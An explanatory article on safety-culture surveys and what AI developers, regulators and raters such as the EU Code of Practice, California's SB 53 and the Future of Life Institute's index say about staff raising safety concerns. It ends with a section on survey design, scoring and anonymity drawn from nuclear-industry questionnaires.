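# Safety-culture surveys at AI developers and how organisations act on adverse results

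## What safety culture is and why organisations ask their staff about it

In a safety-culture survey, an organisation asks its employees how much weight safety carries in their daily work, whether they feel able to raise concerns, and whether anyone acts on those concerns. Staff usually answer anonymously or in confidence. Nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and medical practices have all used such surveys. BP's refineries underwent a similar examination after the 2005 Texas City explosion. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 raises the subject for companies that build general-purpose AI models.

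A survey changes nothing by itself, and most of the difficulty comes afterwards, when managers have to decide whether to act on a bad score, what caused it and who will fix the problem.

### Origin and definition

In early 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded just after launch, and the Chernobyl reactor accident followed three months later. According to *The essentials of safety culture* (2017), a booklet from Icsi, a French institute for industrial safety, operator error alone could not explain either disaster. Investigators found that failures had built up gradually inside the organisations, and that widely shared ways of thinking and working did not fit with safe operation.

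The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on Chernobyl and expanded on it two years later (IAEA, 1998). Neither report settled what the term meant or how to assess it. The panel tried to do both in *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991). It defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes safety an overriding priority, so that nuclear plant safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance".

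The panel chose those words to cover structures as well as attitudes. In its account, a safety culture is made up of the framework that managers build and how staff respond to it. The framework consists of a written policy, clear lines of responsibility, enough money and people, and an internal unit that scrutinises safety practices and reports to senior management. The policy should make clear that safety overrides production targets and project schedules where necessary.

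The definition has since widened. The IAEA's web page *Safety Culture* refers to "protection and safety issues" instead of nuclear plant safety. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, traces that wording to a 2016 IAEA standard. Icsi's *The essentials of safety culture*, a web page that accompanies the booklet, has a more useful description for a company that handles no radiation. In its account, every firm has to trade safety off against quality, finance and the market, and a strong safety culture gives safety more weight in those trade-offs. In general terms, safety culture means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when other goals compete with it.

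A definition like this is too easy to agree with. The panel expected everyone in the nuclear industry to read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already". It answered that attitudes are invisible but have visible effects, which an assessor should use to test the underlying attitudes. It attached a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves, and warned against using the list as a checklist.

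### Climate and culture

A questionnaire measures safety climate, which is what staff say at a given time about how their organisation treats safety. *Patient safety and safety culture in primary health care*, a systematic review, cites a definition of climate as "shared employee perceptions of the priority of safety", both in the unit and in the wider organisation. On this view, climate describes what is happening and culture explains why. An IAEA leaflet on safety culture makes a similar distinction. It describes behaviour as the surface of a culture, with shared assumptions beneath it that people rarely state. An assessor has to infer these assumptions from what people do and the norms they express.

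In 2010, assessors examined safety culture at the Norwegian National Rail Administration using a questionnaire and interviews, and the two methods gave different results. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, concluded that a questionnaire alone is not enough. By the time of a follow-up study in 2011, the administration had put significant effort into improvements, but these suffered from organisational weaknesses similar to those they were meant to correct. Rolfsen advised the administration to hold off on further specific actions until it had got better at managing change and at understanding the values and assumptions behind its everyday practice.

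This example covers only one organisation, so it cannot show how often climate and culture diverge, but doubt about questionnaires is widespread. *Development of a New Index to Assessing the Safety Culture* describes them as the most common tool in the field and notes that researchers often judge them unable to reveal a culture fully.

### What staff know, and why they may keep it to themselves

Although staff answers are an imperfect guide, organisations ask for them mostly because staff hold information that reaches managers late or never. For example, staff may use a workaround, an informal way past a slow or broken step, while the paperwork leads managers to believe the procedure works. If a supervisor dismisses a warning, the person who gave it may be the only one who remembers it. Technical tests do not supply this information, because they cover only what their designers thought to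 check, under the conditions they chose, and do not show whether somebody rushed the test to meet a deadline.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a campaign group often critical of the American nuclear regulator, says plant workers are the people most likely to detect a safety problem when it arises. Regulators take a similar view. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Defence* counts frontline workers' expertise as a benefit to management. The threats to a safety culture that it lists include production pressure, complacency, tolerance of inadequate systems and the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept departures from the rules as ordinary.

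Production pressure is hard to see from outside. In 2004 the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well on Snorre A, a platform in the North Sea. Gas engulfed the platform and by luck did not ignite. Most of the crew left by helicopter, but about 35 people stayed and eventually brought the well under control, violating several safety regulations to do so. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) argue that the company lost control because safety-critical work had become caught up in a culture of optimising business performance. If they are right, no instrument on the platform could have registered the cause, and the people planning and doing the work were better placed to notice it.

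Staff who have safety concerns may still not raise them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, has worked on this problem for three decades and developed terms for it. In the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), a chilling effect occurs when an event, decision or policy change makes people think that their employer suppresses or discourages safety concerns. When the effect spreads beyond an isolated case to several people, shifts, groups or levels of the organisation, the NRC calls this a chilled work environment.

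When staff believe a colleague was punished for raising a concern, they may stop raising their own, even if no retaliation took place and they never met the person involved. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) advises senior managers to consider how the workforce will see even a legitimate dismissal or demotion of someone who has raised a concern, and to explain the decision or delay it while they review it.

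The same guidance describes a chilled work environment in terms of fear of retaliation, but it also notes that employees are less willing to speak up when the process for resolving concerns does not work. A chilled work environment is therefore best understood as one where staff hold back safety concerns because they fear retaliation or expect to be ignored.

Lochbaum (2017) reports that in 1997, 39 per cent of the workforce at the Millstone plant in Connecticut knew of colleagues who had suffered for raising safety concerns. In 2010 the NRC stepped in at San Onofre, in California, after a quarter of the workers who contacted it said they would expect retaliation for voicing a concern. In a 2012 survey of the NRC's own workforce, 39 per cent felt unable to take a safety concern to their supervisor without fear of retaliation.

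These figures should not be ranked against each other. A single notorious case could account for much of the Millstone figure, since respondents were asked whether they knew of one. The San Onofre figure covers only workers who had gone to the regulator, who are not a random sample. The NRC figure is the most direct of the three because it concerns the respondents' own fear. It shows that fear of retaliation also existed at the agency that wrote the definitions, and later results point the same way. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, only 68 per cent of NRC employees in a 2015 survey said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

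US law forbids retaliation against nuclear workers who raise safety concerns, but no regulation covers a poor environment for raising them. NRC staff therefore cannot issue a notice of violation to a plant just because its workers don't speak up, if the plant has not retaliated against anyone.

### How a survey differs from other sources of information

Most organisations already have several ways of learning about safety problems. Reporting channels, such as hotlines and concerns offices, depend on somebody coming forward with a specific complaint. The NRC received between 170 and 270 allegations a year from 2019 to 2023, and concerns about a chilling effect were the largest category of reactor-related allegations, at 13 per cent. Each allegation gives investigators something definite to check, but a lack of complaints could mean either that there are few problems or that nobody trusts the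 channel. A survey asks everyone, including people who would never file a complaint, and it can ask directly whether they would. Its results are less detailed, because an anonymous "disagree" doesn't identify a specific fault and nobody can contact the respondent to find out more.

A survey can be done before anything goes wrong, whereas an incident investigation starts afterwards and works backwards from one event through documents and testimony. Staff on Snorre A filled in a safety-culture survey in 2003, the year before the blowout. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares that survey with two later investigations to test how well such surveys predict trouble.

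A technical audit compares equipment, records and procedures with a standard. It can find a missing inspection, but it is a poor way to tell whether the people who signed off the others were paying attention. The IAEA panel wrote in 1991 that good practices are not sufficient if people apply them mechanically.

The NRC suggests reading these sources together, for example by comparing the number of complaints that staff take to the regulator with the number they raise inside the company, or by tracking the share of concerns that arrive anonymously. It adds that no single indicator is enough to identify a weakness, and that there is no absolute measure of an unhealthy environment. Survey results also depend on who responds. The review of primary care mentioned above describes a German study with a low response rate, where the doctors and assistants who replied may have been those already interested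 in patient safety, which would make the results too favourable.

### From one survey to the next

Using a survey to change a workplace takes seven steps: ask staff, interpret their answers, compare the results with a trigger for action, find the causes, assign actions, verify them, and ask staff again. An invented example shows how the steps fit together.

Suppose a company surveys its staff as the NRC advises. It has an outside body run the survey, tells staff beforehand how it will protect their identity and use their answers, and lets them reply during working hours. In a team of 40 who test products before launch, 14 say they would not raise a concern that might delay a launch, compared with one in ten people across the company. To interpret this result, the company needs to ask whether enough of the team replied, whether they understood the question, and what their written comments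 add.

The company then compares the result with a trigger, a rule set in advance for how it must respond to a given result. In this case, if more than a quarter of any team give this answer, the company must hold interviews within a month. The team's 35 per cent is an adverse result, one that falls below a set level, worsens, or shows one group far worse off than the rest. In the interviews, testers explain that the last colleague who delayed a launch lost her position as team lead, and that the manager who made that decision had a bonus that depended on the launch date.

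Once the company knows the cause, it can assign a corrective action, a specific change meant to remove that cause. In this case, the action moves decisions about delays to an executive with no stake in the date. It has a named owner responsible for completing it, a deadline and a test of completion. The company records all of this in its corrective action programme, the system in which it logs problems, ranks them and tracks them until they close. To verify the action, somebody first checks that the new rule is in force. Some months later, an effectiveness review checks whether the rule had its intended effect, for instance whether testers have since raised concerns and what happened to those concerns. The team answers the same question again at the next survey. By then staff should have heard about the earlier results and the resulting plan, which the NRC thinks may encourage them to take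 part.

Managers can miss a problem or explain away a bad score if nobody surveys staff, interprets the answers, or decides in advance which results require action. If nobody finds the cause or assigns the work, they treat a symptom or do nothing. If nobody checks that the fix worked and surveys staff again, managers can count an action as finished while the fear that prompted it remains, and staff who saw no change have less reason to answer honestly next time.

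### Where this bears on AI developers

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and uses them or sells access to them; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Its most consequential safety decisions concern training (whether to start, continue or halt work on a model), internal use (what the model may do inside the company before outsiders have it) and release. Many of these companies have a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, which usually requires tests. The executives who make the decisions see the test results, but someone has to tell them if the team ran out of time to finish the tests, an engineer noticed odd behaviour during training and ignored it, or colleagues switched off a safeguard because it slowed them down. Speaking up may also be harder than in a power plant,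 where staff can often compare a reading with an established limit. A week before launch, an AI tester with an odd result may have only a suspicion to report, and it could well turn out to be nothing.

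## What AI developers are expected to do and what they publish

Neither European nor American rules appear to require a company to find out whether its staff would speak up about a danger. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, mentioning anonymous surveys once in a list of examples. American state laws protect people who report a danger, but a company can't learn from those protections how many others kept quiet. Developers publish a fair amount about how to file a report and almost nothing about whether staff trust the process.

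### The EU's Code of Practice

Companies can voluntarily sign and follow the Code to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. Independent experts led its drafting and assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

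Under Measure 8.3 of the chapter, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". They also promise appropriate measures to ensure that the people who manage systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The drafters gave seven examples of what would indicate such a culture:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
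2. People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. Staff who assess and reduce risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias and to avoid excessive risk-taking.
4. In anonymous surveys, staff turn out to be comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, to know the channels for doing so and to understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
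6. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it.

The survey example covers comfort with raising concerns, awareness of the channels for doing so, and knowledge of the framework, but only comfort is part of safety climate. A company could improve the other two with an annual email and a short quiz while people stayed as reluctant to raise concerns as before. Comfort is also an incomplete measure, because an engineer may feel comfortable raising a concern but not bother if she thinks everyone will ignore it.

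The indicator also requires a favourable survey result, so running a survey is not enough to meet it. A company whose survey finds frightened staff has learned something, but it does no better on this item than a company that never ran a survey, and it now holds a document that records the problem. If regulators read the item literally, a cautious legal department has a reason to advise against running a survey.

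The example about reporting channels covers what happens after someone raises a concern. How often staff use a channel is not very informative by itself. Whether the company acts on reports is more informative, but the example describes that action only with the word "appropriately". The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This definition gives the purpose of the response but doesn't specify how soon the company must respond, who decides on the response or whether the person who raised the concern is told the outcome.

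No signatory has to meet all seven examples, because the drafters joined them with "and/or". This looser wording is probably deliberate, since elsewhere in the chapter they introduced lists with "including", which their glossary defines as making the listed items a minimum. They set no frequency or minimum response rate for surveys, and they neither defined a bad score nor required any action after one. They set firm rules on other subjects. For example, if a company's model plays a part in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company normally has five days to report it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

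A signatory that ignored all seven examples would still have a weak case for having complied. In the chapter's opening principles, signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, and that everyone should interpret the measures in light of their purpose. The AI Office could therefore argue that a company with thousands of staff has not taken appropriate measures if it does not know whether they feel able to speak up. The company could reply that another principle ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk, and that it has chosen other examples from the list.

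The Code does not require companies to publish survey results either. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and of their reports on individual models, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can ask for more, including records of the processes, measures and key decisions in a company's risk management. Survey results might count as such records, though a company could dispute this.

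### Who answers for risk under the Code

Developers need someone to receive bad survey results. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body. Ownership means managing the risks themselves. Support and monitoring go to at least one senior executive, who helps assess and reduce risk and monitors that work. Assurance means telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the work is adequate. The drafters suggested giving this last job to a head of internal audit, supported by an audit function and by outside help where appropriate. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared this division of responsibility with company frameworks.

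An owner in this sense is responsible for a risk for as long as it exists, while the owner of a corrective action has one task to finish by a set date. A company needs both, and filling the posts in Measure 8.1 does not assign anyone to carry out corrective actions.

The division of jobs matters for surveys because the executive who owns a risk may also want the launch to go ahead. That executive is a poor choice to decide whether a team's reluctance to speak is serious. The people responsible for oversight or assurance would be better placed to handle the results, but Measure 8.3 doesn't assign survey results to any of the four jobs. Measure 8.2 does require the board and senior management to ensure that the people who hold these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

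### Signatories and enforcement

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI had signed the whole Code by April 2026, according to the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list. Companies that have not signed the Code have to show by other means that they comply with the Act.

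The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these companies since August 2026. The Code is only one way of complying with the Act, so a signatory that ran no survey would not be in breach for that reason alone. Meta has never signed the Code. It is unclear whether the Commission has questioned any company about its risk culture.

The experts who chaired the drafting thought whistleblowers in AI had too little legal protection. In a statement published with the chapter, they urged the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for AI-related disclosures that would allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights they have when they report to national authorities.

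### What American rules add

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. This may discourage companies from committing to safety-culture surveys, because a company that wrote an annual staff survey into its framework might be fined for skipping a year, while one that made no such commitment would not.

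The statute is more specific about whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies, summarises the main provisions. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the statute. It must also run an anonymous internal channel where employees can raise the same kinds of concerns in good faith, and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's actions. Illinois's SB 315 has matching provisions.

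Monthly updates are a firmer standard than the Code's "acted upon appropriately", because an inspector can check whether the company sent them. But the protection requires evidence of a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, which a tester with an odd result a week before launch may not have.

SB 315 also requires independent audits, which could show outsiders what a company's culture is like if the auditors chose to examine it. Auditors who only compare the company's conduct with its published framework will find few promises about culture to check.

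New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the legal news service Mondaq. The Future of Life Institute cited California and Illinois laws, but not New York's, when it matched American laws to its whistleblowing criteria, which suggests that the Act adds little on whistleblowing.

In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Measure 8.1 includes the same kinds of structure. The reported outline of the accord does not address whether staff can raise concerns.

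### What company frameworks offer staff

The Future of Life Institute compared the Code's culture measure with the late 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several companies have since replaced those versions. According to the comparison, none of the five frameworks included a survey of whether staff feel able to raise concerns. The frameworks differed considerably on what happens when someone raises a concern.

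Anthropic had anonymous channels for staff to report breaches of its framework to the board and to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. It also barred non-disparagement clauses, agreements not to criticise the company, that could discourage people from speaking up about safety. In February 2026 it revised its separate policy on reporting breaches. The company told the Future of Life Institute that the new version has more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

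OpenAI's framework let employees read summaries of test results and of recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards, subject to confidentiality limits. A tester could use these summaries to check whether her finding had reached the people making the decision. The company also committed to track and investigate each report of a possible violation and to take proportionate corrective action. Of the five, this is the closest to a corrective action programme, though it covers individual reports and would not detect a pattern in survey answers.

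Google DeepMind's framework included no internal reporting channel or protection against retaliation. Google's general code of conduct includes both and applies to its extended workforce as well as its employees. The difference is partly due to where Google keeps its rules, but a company-wide code does not necessarily cover how a researcher should report that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

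Meta's 2025 framework had no such provisions either. The company has since told the Future of Life Institute that it is developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its newer framework and serious dangers to the public. Reports could be anonymous, and all would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee concerned about a decision by the Chief AI Officer might reasonably hesitate to use the procedure.

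xAI's framework of August 2025 stated that employees could take concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Alone among the five, it also mentioned an employee survey. That survey, however, is about important future developments in AI, and xAI listed it among the things it intended to publish. It asks staff what they expect the technology to do. An employee could fill it in every quarter without ever having a chance to report that somebody had rushed a test. The Future of Life Institute filed it under transparency and did not count it towards culture, which seems right.

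Ratings of published frameworks are prone to this sort of confusion because raters work from the text. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI produced the most detailed ratings, scoring twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They included risk culture as one of six parts of risk governance. They assessed whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and warned that documents may not reflect what companies do. Scores produced this way depend heavily on what a rater accepts as a commitment, and an entry for "staff survey" gives little information unless someone has read the survey's questions.

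Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for governance was 20 per cent, but a company that matched the best practice among the twelve on each governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent, the largest such gap in the study. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which Measure 8.1 relies on for assurance. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. A company with neither an internal audit function nor a risk officer would have to work out who should receive an adverse survey result.

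### How outsiders rate whistleblowing and governance

The most recent ratings come from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Institute staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, although Z.ai skipped the questions on whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert covered the areas they knew and weighed the indicators as they saw fit.

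The institute itself rated the whistleblowing policies. It used 29 criteria drawn from an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's whistleblower directive, with some additions for AI, and gave each a score from 0 to 10. The panel saw those scores before it graded governance.

| Company | Full whistleblowing policy public | Policy quality (0–10) | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
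| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | C- |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | F |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | F |

The scores behind the averages were uneven. The top four companies did well on who can report, what they can report and which channels they can use. Anthropic got full marks for a system that lets investigators put questions to anonymous reporters, while OpenAI, Google and Meta scored zero on that criterion. Only OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and for giving feedback within three months.

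Scores were much lower on the criteria about whether the reporting system works. All nine companies scored zero for measuring effectiveness, which would include tracking the outcomes of reports, cases of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. All nine also scored zero for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation ends, and for having an outside body certify the system. Companies have described how they receive reports, but hardly any have shown how they would know if people had stopped reporting.

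The institute also gave a zero wherever it found no information, so some companies may measure these things without publishing it. Some of the scoring is also hard to follow. Anthropic got zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although the institute's late-2025 comparison had recorded an anonymous route to the board. The policy changed between the two assessments, so either the route had been removed or the raters wanted something more specific.

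The governance grade is even less of a measure of culture, because it combines the whistleblowing scores with the company's legal structure and its record of dismissals, disputes and secrecy agreements. Reviewers thought the record did not match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. They disagreed about how to treat the lack of evidence on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation.

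### No published surveys

In the index's notes on best practice, the Future of Life Institute expects a company to have at least one anonymised survey in which 70 per cent or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". It does not explain why it chose 70 per cent. The NRC scored 68 per cent on a similar question in 2015, just below that threshold.

The institute's evidence on reporting culture includes no such survey for any of the nine companies. It consists of press reports, court cases, leaks and company statements. The institute concedes that relying on observable practices may undervalue things that are hard to measure, such as safety culture.

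No AI developer appears to have published the questions or results of a safety-culture survey of its staff. Some may well run such surveys privately, perhaps as part of a general survey of employee satisfaction, but an outsider would have no way of knowing. Large companies elsewhere do release related information. According to the Future of Life Institute, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are all highly open about their internal whistleblowing systems, and practice among such companies includes publishing annual whistleblowing statistics.

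## How a staff survey is built and what its scores can show

Some of the best-documented safety-culture questionnaires come from nuclear power. In 2022 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear safety in Great Britain, commissioned University of Manchester researchers to write one for the whole industry. According to *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023), the ONR did this because some earlier questionnaires lacked strong validity, meaning they might not measure what they claimed to. All 17 organisations that run Britain's licensed nuclear sites contributed. In the finished survey, the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI), staff rate how far they agree with each of 60 statements.

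### What the questions cover

In *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, Siegl, Clarke and colleagues sorted the survey's statements into six dimensions and 15 sub-dimensions. The table shows average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, from a trial version that 3,480 workers at 15 of the 17 organisations answered in April 2023.

| Dimension | Average | Sub-dimensions | Example statement |
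|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership | 3.77 | Communication 3.80, consistency 3.59, openness 3.91 | "Senior leaders set clear safety standards" |
| Line management | 4.12 | Communication 4.01, consistency 4.28, openness 4.07 | "My line manager says one thing about safety but does another" (reversed) |
| Immersion | 3.79 | Feeling valued 3.54, disengaged 1.96 (lower is better) | "I tend to switch off when safety is talked about" |
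| Accountability | 3.44 | Presence of accountability 3.40, blame versus just culture 3.47 | "People at this organisation get away with poor safety behaviour" (reversed) |
| Challenge | 4.40 | Questioning attitude 4.33, sensitivity to weak signals 4.46 | "I challenge procedures if they do not seem safe" |
| Reporting | 3.80 | Feeling safe 3.81, confidence 3.44, informed compliance 4.17 | "Safety concerns are acted on as soon as they are raised" |

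Workers were more confident that they could report a concern safely (3.81) than that anyone would act on it (3.44). The survey example in the EU's Code of Practice covers only whether workers feel able to report concerns safely.

Production pressure and learning have no dimension of their own. Siegl and colleagues put learning mostly under leadership, as openness to new ideas, and under accountability, as a fair response to mistakes. They cover pressure by asking staff to judge whether leaders put safety first as often as they claim. A company worried about pressure from launch dates might want to ask about it more directly. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed a survey of American nuclear plants with a separate group of statements on priorities, including "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over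 production goals". Organisations that use the NISCI can't change its wording, but they can add up to five scaled statements and five open questions.

Safer Care Victoria's *Victorian Safety Culture Guide* (2024) describes an Australian version of the hospital survey developed by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. This version has sections on managers, communication and the reporting of patient-safety problems, and it asks separately about a person's own unit and about the hospital. The NISCI instead separates levels of management. An AI developer might need both distinctions, because a researcher may trust her team and her manager but not the executives who decide on a launch.

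### Writing statements that people read the same way

The Manchester researchers began by reviewing the existing literature and interviewing ten experts. They then held 15 interviews at eight nuclear organisations, asking people about their own experience of safety, and drafted statements from these interviews and older surveys. In 14 further interviews, employees and contractors filled in the draft and described aloud what came to mind at each statement. Some stumbled over "front-line workers", so the researchers changed it to "workers". Participants also said repeatedly that their answers about leadership would depend on which leaders were meant, so the researchers wrote separate statements for senior leaders and line managers. The extra length proved justified, because line managers later scored far higher than senior leaders on whether their actions match their words.

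An AI developer would learn a lot from the same exercise, because "safety" is a vaguer word there than in a power station. One engineer might think of offensive chatbot answers, another of stolen model files, and a third of a model that helps somebody make a weapon. All three could agree that their company takes safety seriously while meaning different things by "safety".

The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Assessment Guidance* lists misunderstood terms, leading questions and a tendency to phrase every statement positively among the common faults of surveys. Reversed statements, where agreement is a bad sign, help balance the positive ones. They also help identify careless answers. Someone who agrees both that senior leaders practise what they preach and that these leaders care less about safety than they claim is probably not reading the statements carefully. Before scoring, the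 analyst flips the answers to reversed statements, so that a 1 becomes a 5.

People also rate themselves more favourably than they rate their employers. In the American survey, statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7, far above everything else, and had the weakest links to how well plants performed. This casts some doubt on the NISCI's highest score, 4.40 for challenge. Siegl and colleagues take it as a sign that levels of challenge in the industry are very high, but most of the sample statements on that dimension begin with "I". Statements about what colleagues do, or what happened to the last concern somebody raised, give respondents less room to flatter themselves.

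The American survey also offered a "do not know" option. Without one, a new employee who has never seen a concern raised has to guess or pick the middle of the scale, and the analyst cannot tell that answer from a considered one.

### From answers to a score

The two common ways to summarise the answers are the mean, as in the table, and the share of favourable answers, usually "agree" or "strongly agree". The Future of Life Institute's 70 per cent mark for staff who can raise concerns without fear is a share of this kind.

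An average score and a percentage of favourable answers can both hide negative answers. Suppose that in one team of 20, ten people answer 3 and ten answer 4, while in another, ten answer 2 and ten answer 5. Both teams average 3.5 with half their answers favourable, but only the second contains anyone who disagrees with the statement. The full spread of answers should therefore accompany any summary figure. ONR's software charts negative, neutral and positive answers separately, and ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2025) warns that averages can mask areas that need improvement.

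The favourable share also depends on whether "don't know" answers count towards the total. If 60 people out of 100 agree, 20 disagree and 20 don't know, the score is 60 per cent with the "don't know" answers included and 75 per cent without them. A company that changed its rule between surveys could therefore report a large improvement even if staff had answered the same way both times.

Comparisons with an industry average also depend on how the average is weighted. The table gives every worker equal weight. ONR's 2025 guide gives every organisation equal weight so that large ones do not dominate, which raises the average for confidence in the response to concerns from 3.44 to 3.64. The organisations with more respondents must therefore have scored lower. An organisation scoring 3.55 is above average by the first method and below it by the second.

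### Reliability and structure

Several statements on one topic give a steadier measure than a single statement, provided that they really concern the same thing. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. It depends on the correlations between answers, a correlation being a figure from −1 to +1 for how closely two things rise and fall together. For k statements with an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly:

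α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Morrow and colleagues report an alpha of 0.90 for six statements about willingness to raise concerns, and 0.96 for twenty about management's commitment to safety. By this formula, the average correlation was about 0.60 among the six statements and 0.55 among the twenty, so the second set's alpha was higher only because it had more statements. A high alpha also does not show that people answered honestly, because people who answer every question guardedly are consistent too.

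Factor analysis checks whether the statements fall into the groups the designers intended, by finding sets of statements whose answers rise and fall together. Morrow and colleagues randomly split their respondents in half. In the first half they found nine groups among 110 statements, then dropped 50 statements that were confusing, repetitive or unrelated to the rest. They tested the remaining 60 on the second half. The Manchester researchers instead began with a theory and tested how well the answers fitted it. They cut their survey from 90 statements to 68 after a first trial with 952 people, and to 60 after a second. The final version scored 0.92 on one standard index and the American survey scored 0.88, against a conventional minimum of 0.90.

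A survey can pass such tests even if its dimensions overlap heavily. In the American results, management commitment and decision-making correlated at 0.93, so a plant that scored well on one nearly always scored well on the other. Scores on nine dimensions from a survey like this therefore give a board far fewer than nine separate findings.

A group average is also only meaningful if the group's members have broadly similar views. Morrow and colleagues tested how stable each plant's average was. The overall score and four of the nine topics met the usual cut-off. Plants differed less clearly on willingness to raise concerns than on six of the other topics, so it was probably among the five that fell short. If so, the average of 46 responses per plant was too few for a reliable score on the topic that matters most to a company worried that staff aren't speaking up.

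### Anonymity and small groups

In an anonymous survey, nobody can connect an answer with the person who gave it, whereas in a confidential survey somebody, often an outside firm, can do so but promises not to tell the employer. Confidential surveys are easier to manage. The organisers of the American survey emailed about 100 randomly chosen people at each plant and reminded those who had not replied, so they must have been able to tell who had. Staff reach the NISCI through a web link or QR code that their employer sends round. A shared link protects people better, but the organisers cannot tell whom to remind or easily stop somebody from answering twice.

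People can sometimes be identified from a survey that leaves out their names. The American survey asked for each person's plant, work group and whether they were permanent staff or a contractor, and a small work group may have only one contractor. ONR does not let employers download individual answers, even without names. According to ONR's *Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, a web page for users, it would otherwise have to warn staff that their employer might be able to identify them, and fewer people might take part. Staff still have to trust ONR, rather than their manager, because ONR's administrators can see the results, though its policy is not to pass attributable results to its inspectors.

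For similar reasons, organisers withhold results for very small groups. ONR's software requires at least ten responses. Even with a minimum, subtracting one published result from another can still reveal a small group's answers. Suppose a department has 30 respondents, 22 of them favourable, and its largest team has 26, with 21 favourable. Anyone who sees both results can work out that only one of the other four people answered favourably. To prevent this, the organisers would have to publish only the department's result.

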